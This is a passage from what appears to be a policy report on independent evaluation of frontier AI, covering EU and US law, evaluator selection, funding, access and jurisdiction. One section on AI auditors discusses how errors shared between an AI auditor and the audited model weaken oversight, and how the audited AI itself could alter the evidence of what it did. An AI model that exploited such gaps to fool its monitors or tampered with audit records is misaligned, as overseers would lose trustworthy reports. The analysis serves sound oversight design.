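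*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four options. Government institutes could write the tests alone, write them with contractors, fund outsiders to write them, or leave them to developers. The choice would depend on factors such as secrecy, expertise and the size of the danger. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information, so government should write it. For a test of whether a model helps beginners to use public knowledge about pathogens, the memo recommends funding several outside groups.

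The memo's most useful idea for independence is that a public body could broker the access that outside evaluators need from developers. A developer can drop a small nonprofit with few consequences, but might hesitate to offend a government. The broker would also see contracts that the public does not. But its bargaining power would depend on its legal powers. The UK institute tests American models by permission, so it could offer an evaluator little more than its good relations with their developers.

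Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers might run the most critical tests for other countries' institutes. That would save money and use the best access available, but it would also make the other countries depend on testers with a reason to favour their own country's industry.

### What developers will agree to

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a supplement to the work of a developer's internal teams. It says outsiders can confirm the developer's results, test them with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. This is reasonable, since developers know their models best and a badly designed outside test wastes everyone's time. But it treats outside assessment as a service to the developer, and officials in other countries also need to know what evaluators found on questions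 the developer would have preferred not to ask.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes a little further by committing developers to work with an outsider, but a developer can still choose one it expects to be lenient.

### European law

The EU's AI Act sets strict independence rules for notified bodies, which certify some "high-risk" AI systems. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and the company's competitors. The body and the staff who carry out its assessments may not help design, sell or use such systems, or provide consultancy that threatens their independent judgement.

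The rule on competitors is unusual because most independence rules guard only against evaluators being too lenient. An evaluator that sold software for monitoring AI agents would have trouble meeting a rule like this if it assessed a developer that also sold such software.

The company applying for certification normally chooses its notified body and pays it. The Act gives the body the right to see the data used to train and test the system and, if necessary, the trained model. National authorities approve and supervise notified bodies, and the European Commission can investigate any whose competence it doubts. PIP's certifier worked under a similar division of roles, so the weak point is still that companies choose their own certifiers.

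A certifier based outside the EU can do this work only if it meets equivalent requirements and the EU has an agreement with its country. Without such an agreement, a British evaluator could not certify from London, but it could set up a company in Ireland and apply there.

An amendment to the EU AI Act adopted in June 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, to December 2027, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) report in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* The duties for AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate start in August 2028. Many high-risk systems will never need a notified body, because the Act lets their makers do the assessment themselves.

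None of this covers METR's or Apollo's work on general-purpose models. That work falls under the EU's code of practice, whose signatories must get independent external evaluations. But Brundage and colleagues point out that the duty holds only if the developer can find qualified evaluators. This is understandable in a small field, but it puts slightly less pressure on developers when evaluators are scarce. The code also does not define what access is "appropriate". Signatories find it easier to show that they comply with the AI Act, but as of January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

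The Act's strongest provision is the Commission's power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer then neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, and can be fined for refusing access. The Act mentions access through the developer's ordinary interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that commented on the Commission's draft rules for using this power, the draft extends this access to the model's weights, the servers that run it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. With that access, the Commission's experts would depend less on a developer's goodwill than METR or the UK institute does.

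### American law

SB 813, a law California passed in September 2026, lets a state agency recognise "independent verification organisations" that show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any AI company to hire one, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

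Starting in 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks. Connecticut has set up a pilot under which the state can select up to five evaluators.

California's official list of evaluators is likely to help customers who know nothing about them, and a company may want to show that a recognised evaluator approved its product. But a list only excludes the worst evaluators. If ten firms qualify, the developer can still pick the most lenient. A duty to be audited doesn't solve this. In economic models, a rule against hiding verdicts solves it, and so does letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

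The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. The choice of department is questionable because Commerce also promotes exports of American AI. Foreign governments would therefore have reason to doubt a licensed evaluator's assurances, even if nobody at the department ever interfered.

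### When the auditor is also an AI

Many of these rules concern money and jobs, which matter to human auditors, but evaluators increasingly use AI to do the judging. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the ten-government group that ran the joint testing exercises, expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. Another language model often grades the answers, and the guidance advises evaluators to check the grader for bias and compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. The guidance covers how to choose, design and run tests, but has no section on who should pay the evaluator.

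Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The audited party | Another team in the same company | An outside firm paid by the company | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access |
| What do the auditor's AI and the audited AI share? | The same model, tools and servers | Tools, safeguards or servers, but different model versions | At most a cloud provider | No trained component |
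| Who could have altered the evidence? | The audited AI itself | The company or its AI provider | Nobody, once it is recorded, without leaving traces | Nobody, even before it is recorded, unless they break the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is its lowest score. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor relies on the same model as the audited system and on that system's own account of what it did, the audit scores 3 for the appointment, 0 for the model and 0 for the evidence, so its grade is 0. The argument for using the lowest score is that someone who wants an undeserved pass only has to exploit one weakness.

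METR fits the first scale badly. It takes no money from the developers it evaluates, which is better than grade 2, but it has no enforceable access, so it doesn't reach grade 3.

The second scale is the most original. A trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool another, so hiring a second AI auditor adds little if it runs on the same model. Suppose that each of *n* auditors misses a fault with probability *p*, and that any two auditors' misses have a correlation of *ρ*. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The variance of the auditors' average is

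*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

For *m* completely independent auditors, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent auditors the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

At a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82, and a hundred are worth 1.98. As the number of auditors *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent auditors *m* approaches but never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 2 in this case.

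Correlated errors also raise the chance of missing a fault. If two auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, both will miss 1 per cent of all faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 per cent.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.44. But those judges graded text instead of auditing anything, and the formula behind the estimate measures the reliability of an average, not how often every auditor will miss the same fault. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.44, the chance that all nine miss a fault is 4.6 per cent if there are some faults that no auditor can detect. If faults instead vary in difficulty, which is also plausible, the chance is 0.9 per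 cent. Larger panels may therefore be more useful than the estimate of two suggests.

The paper also estimates what share of faults different kinds of audit would find and report. In the worst case, an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family finds and reports 8.9 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for an internal team with a very different AI and well-protected records. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs instead of measuring them, and assumed that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. But the outside firm would do better only if the internal team reported less than about a tenth of what it found. A captured team might report that little, and the pollution auditors in Gujarat came close, but it would take unusually severe pressure.

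A government institute that tests foreign models can grade answers with models from at least two developers, preferably not including the developer of the model under test, and have people check the cases where the grades differ. It should also check some cases where the grades match, because errors shared by the grading models would be found there.

### Comparing the new arrangements with older ones

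The table compares arrangements for AI with four older ones.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | What secures access? | Who checks the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' usual practice | Developer | Developer or donors | The developer's goodwill | Nobody with formal powers |
| AEF-1 standard | Usually the developer | Anyone, if pay doesn't depend on the result | A contract | Readers of its disclosures |
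| Frontier AI auditing | Developer, on standard terms | Developer, until a better system exists | A contract | A proposed inspector of auditors |
| Common AI fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund's agreements with developers | An accreditation body |
| Public broker | A public body or other funder | Governments, foundations or developers | The public body's bargaining | An accreditation body |
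| European Commission evaluation | Commission | Commission | Law | EU courts, if the developer sues |
| *Financial audit in the US* | The company | The company | Law | A public inspector |
| *Issuer-paid bond rating* | The issuer | The issuer | A contract | Financial regulators |
| *Notified body* | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Law | National authorities |
| *Gujarat's trial* | A lottery | A central pool | Law | Engineers who repeat measurements |

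Brundage and colleagues rely most on a comparison with financial audit. The comparison holds for secrecy, because accountants routinely see confidential records and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. It also supports their case for an inspector, since inspection seems to have improved foreign accountants' work.

The comparison with financial auditing does not hold for bargaining power. A listed company needs an audit to keep its shares on the exchange, and there are thousands of listed companies, so an accountant who loses one can find another. An AI developer can usually release a model without an outside evaluation, and an evaluator that loses one developer has few others to work for. Accountants also share detailed standards for what counts as an error, so an inspector can check their judgement more easily than an AI evaluator's.

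Bond ratings are a better guide to how a developer could manipulate the record, because bond issuers and AI developers can both shop for a favorable evaluator. The obvious remedy is a public register that lists each evaluation when it begins, so that readers can see when a report is missing. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to register some of their own safety tests in advance. Extending this to outside evaluations would prevent developers from withdrawing silently, as METR allowed for its *Frontier Risk Report*. A register would work less well against a developer that sounds out evaluators informally and hires the one whose methods it likes.

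The notified body is the closest match to AI evaluation as developers now practise it, so it serves mostly as a warning. One important difference is that EU law gives notified bodies access that AI evaluators must ask for, but lack of access was not the main problem in the PIP breast implant case.

Gujarat's system is the most worth copying because it stopped companies from choosing their own auditors and made auditors report more honestly. However, it relied on a legal requirement that factories be audited and on having hundreds of factories. If a lottery assigned three qualified AI evaluators to four developers, every developer would soon be matched with an evaluator it already knew, and some evaluators would be wrong for the job. It would be better for a fund or regulator to draw at random from the evaluators competent to run a particular test, and to have a second evaluator repeat part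 of the work. Without a law requiring developers to give the chosen evaluator access, a developer could stall until the fund drew another.

### Rules for distributors

Rules for distributors mostly cover the products they sell, not the advice they give. Under the EU's AI Act, a distributor of a high-risk system must check that it has the required mark and documents, and must not sell it if there is reason to think it breaks the rules. A reseller that puts its own name on such a system, or changes it substantially, can take on the duties of the original maker. These rules would catch some unsafe products, but a reseller could obey all of them while recommending whichever model earns it the most.

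The EU's Digital Markets Act bars designated "gatekeeper" platforms from unfairly ranking their own products above rivals', and from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. If the data rule applied to a cloud company, it could limit how the company used what it learned from hosting a developer's model. The ranking rule would do less, because a cloud company can also favour its own model through its sales staff or by giving it more chips.

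Financial advisers face tougher rules on steering clients than AI consultants do. In the EU, investment advisers that call themselves independent cannot keep commissions from the firms whose products they recommend. Britain has banned most commissions on new retail investment advice since 2013. A consulting firm that advises a hospital on AI models faces no comparable rule, even if it calls itself neutral while a developer pays to train its staff and sends it customers. One reason is that legislators expect companies to look after themselves better than savers do, which is a fair assumption for a large bank buying AI but a poor one for a small clinic.

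A rule could bar consultants and resellers from advertising themselves as independent if they take money from AI developers. It would be easy to introduce, but to be useful it would have to cover free training, customer introductions and the margin on the adviser's own products as well as commissions. Many firms would probably give up the label, which they would be free to do, but their customers would at least have a reason to ask why.

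Governments could also set conditions on the AI they buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public agencies require audits of AI they buy for uses like health and defence. When it buys, an agency could ask the reseller to state what it earns on each model it offers, including the reseller's own models. Unlike a general law, this would work in a small country, because the reseller wants the contract.

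### Cost, secrecy, staff and jurisdiction

The contributions that Koivula and Tlaie propose are similar to what the largest American companies pay their accountants, so the leading developers could easily afford them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of an audit might decide whether a small company launches a product. This is a reason to exempt products that pose little risk. *Key Institutional Considerations* gives the example of a model that drafts emails and also screens job applicants, where perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation.

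Frequent releases are a bigger expense. If a developer released ten significantly different versions in a year and each evaluation took 20 working days, one team would spend 200 days on that developer alone. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and new reviews after major changes. This saves labour, but somebody has to decide which changes are major, and a developer deciding alone will be tempted to call most of them minor.

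Developers also fear that evaluators will leak their secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends controls such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine its independence. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's secrets, such as its test questions, need protection too.

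Secure hardware might protect both the developer and the evaluator in an AI test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the idea with a puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a program that anyone can inspect, run it in a sealed part of a computer, and see only the answer. In an AI test, the developer would supply the model and the evaluator would supply the questions. This is harder than the puzzle because each side may also have to supply code that the other cannot inspect. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would not help an evaluator interview employees or read internal messages.

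A shortage of staff may be the strongest objection to strict independence rules. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised evaluators of advanced AI, including government institutes. Many others who could do the work hold shares in a developer, and have had trouble selling them while the companies were private. Anthropic's stock market listing should make that easier for its former employees. In the meantime, the proposal would let such people work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor with no shares. The lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who holds shares, so the lead auditor should have to sign the findings.

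Universities could supply more evaluators. Many of their researchers have the right technical skills and no stake in a developer, although some will want a job at one later. If a government made audits compulsory before it had enough auditors, the work would be rushed and the few existing evaluators would be harder to punish.

Jurisdiction is the hardest of these problems. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are based in the United States or Britain. Foreign evaluators also face legal barriers, since China restricts the transfer of important data abroad and the United States can block deals that would give rival countries access to AI technology. Brundage and colleagues hope that several governments will endorse the same standards and share control of the body that enforces them. This is plausible among allies, but the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to it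 soon. They could still run the same tests on open-weight models without any agreement on access.

In countries without a leading developer, the difficulty is different because evaluators may not control the resources they need for testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. In an international exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running the models. Guaranteed computing power and the right to publish would help Kenyan evaluators more than higher pay.

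Test results from another country can only partly replace local testing. A finding about an English-language hiring tool in California may not hold for the same tool in Nairobi, where applicants, languages and employment law differ. A country could reuse foreign results on general dangers, such as a model's ability to find security flaws, and spend its own money on testing the model in local uses.

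A contract between an evaluator and a developer does not bind the developer's government. Under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, a foreign evaluator's contractual right to access would have no effect. A treaty could protect evaluators from such orders, much as agreements protect nuclear inspectors. Until such a treaty exists, foreign institutes can most safely rely on tests they can run on weights they have already downloaded.
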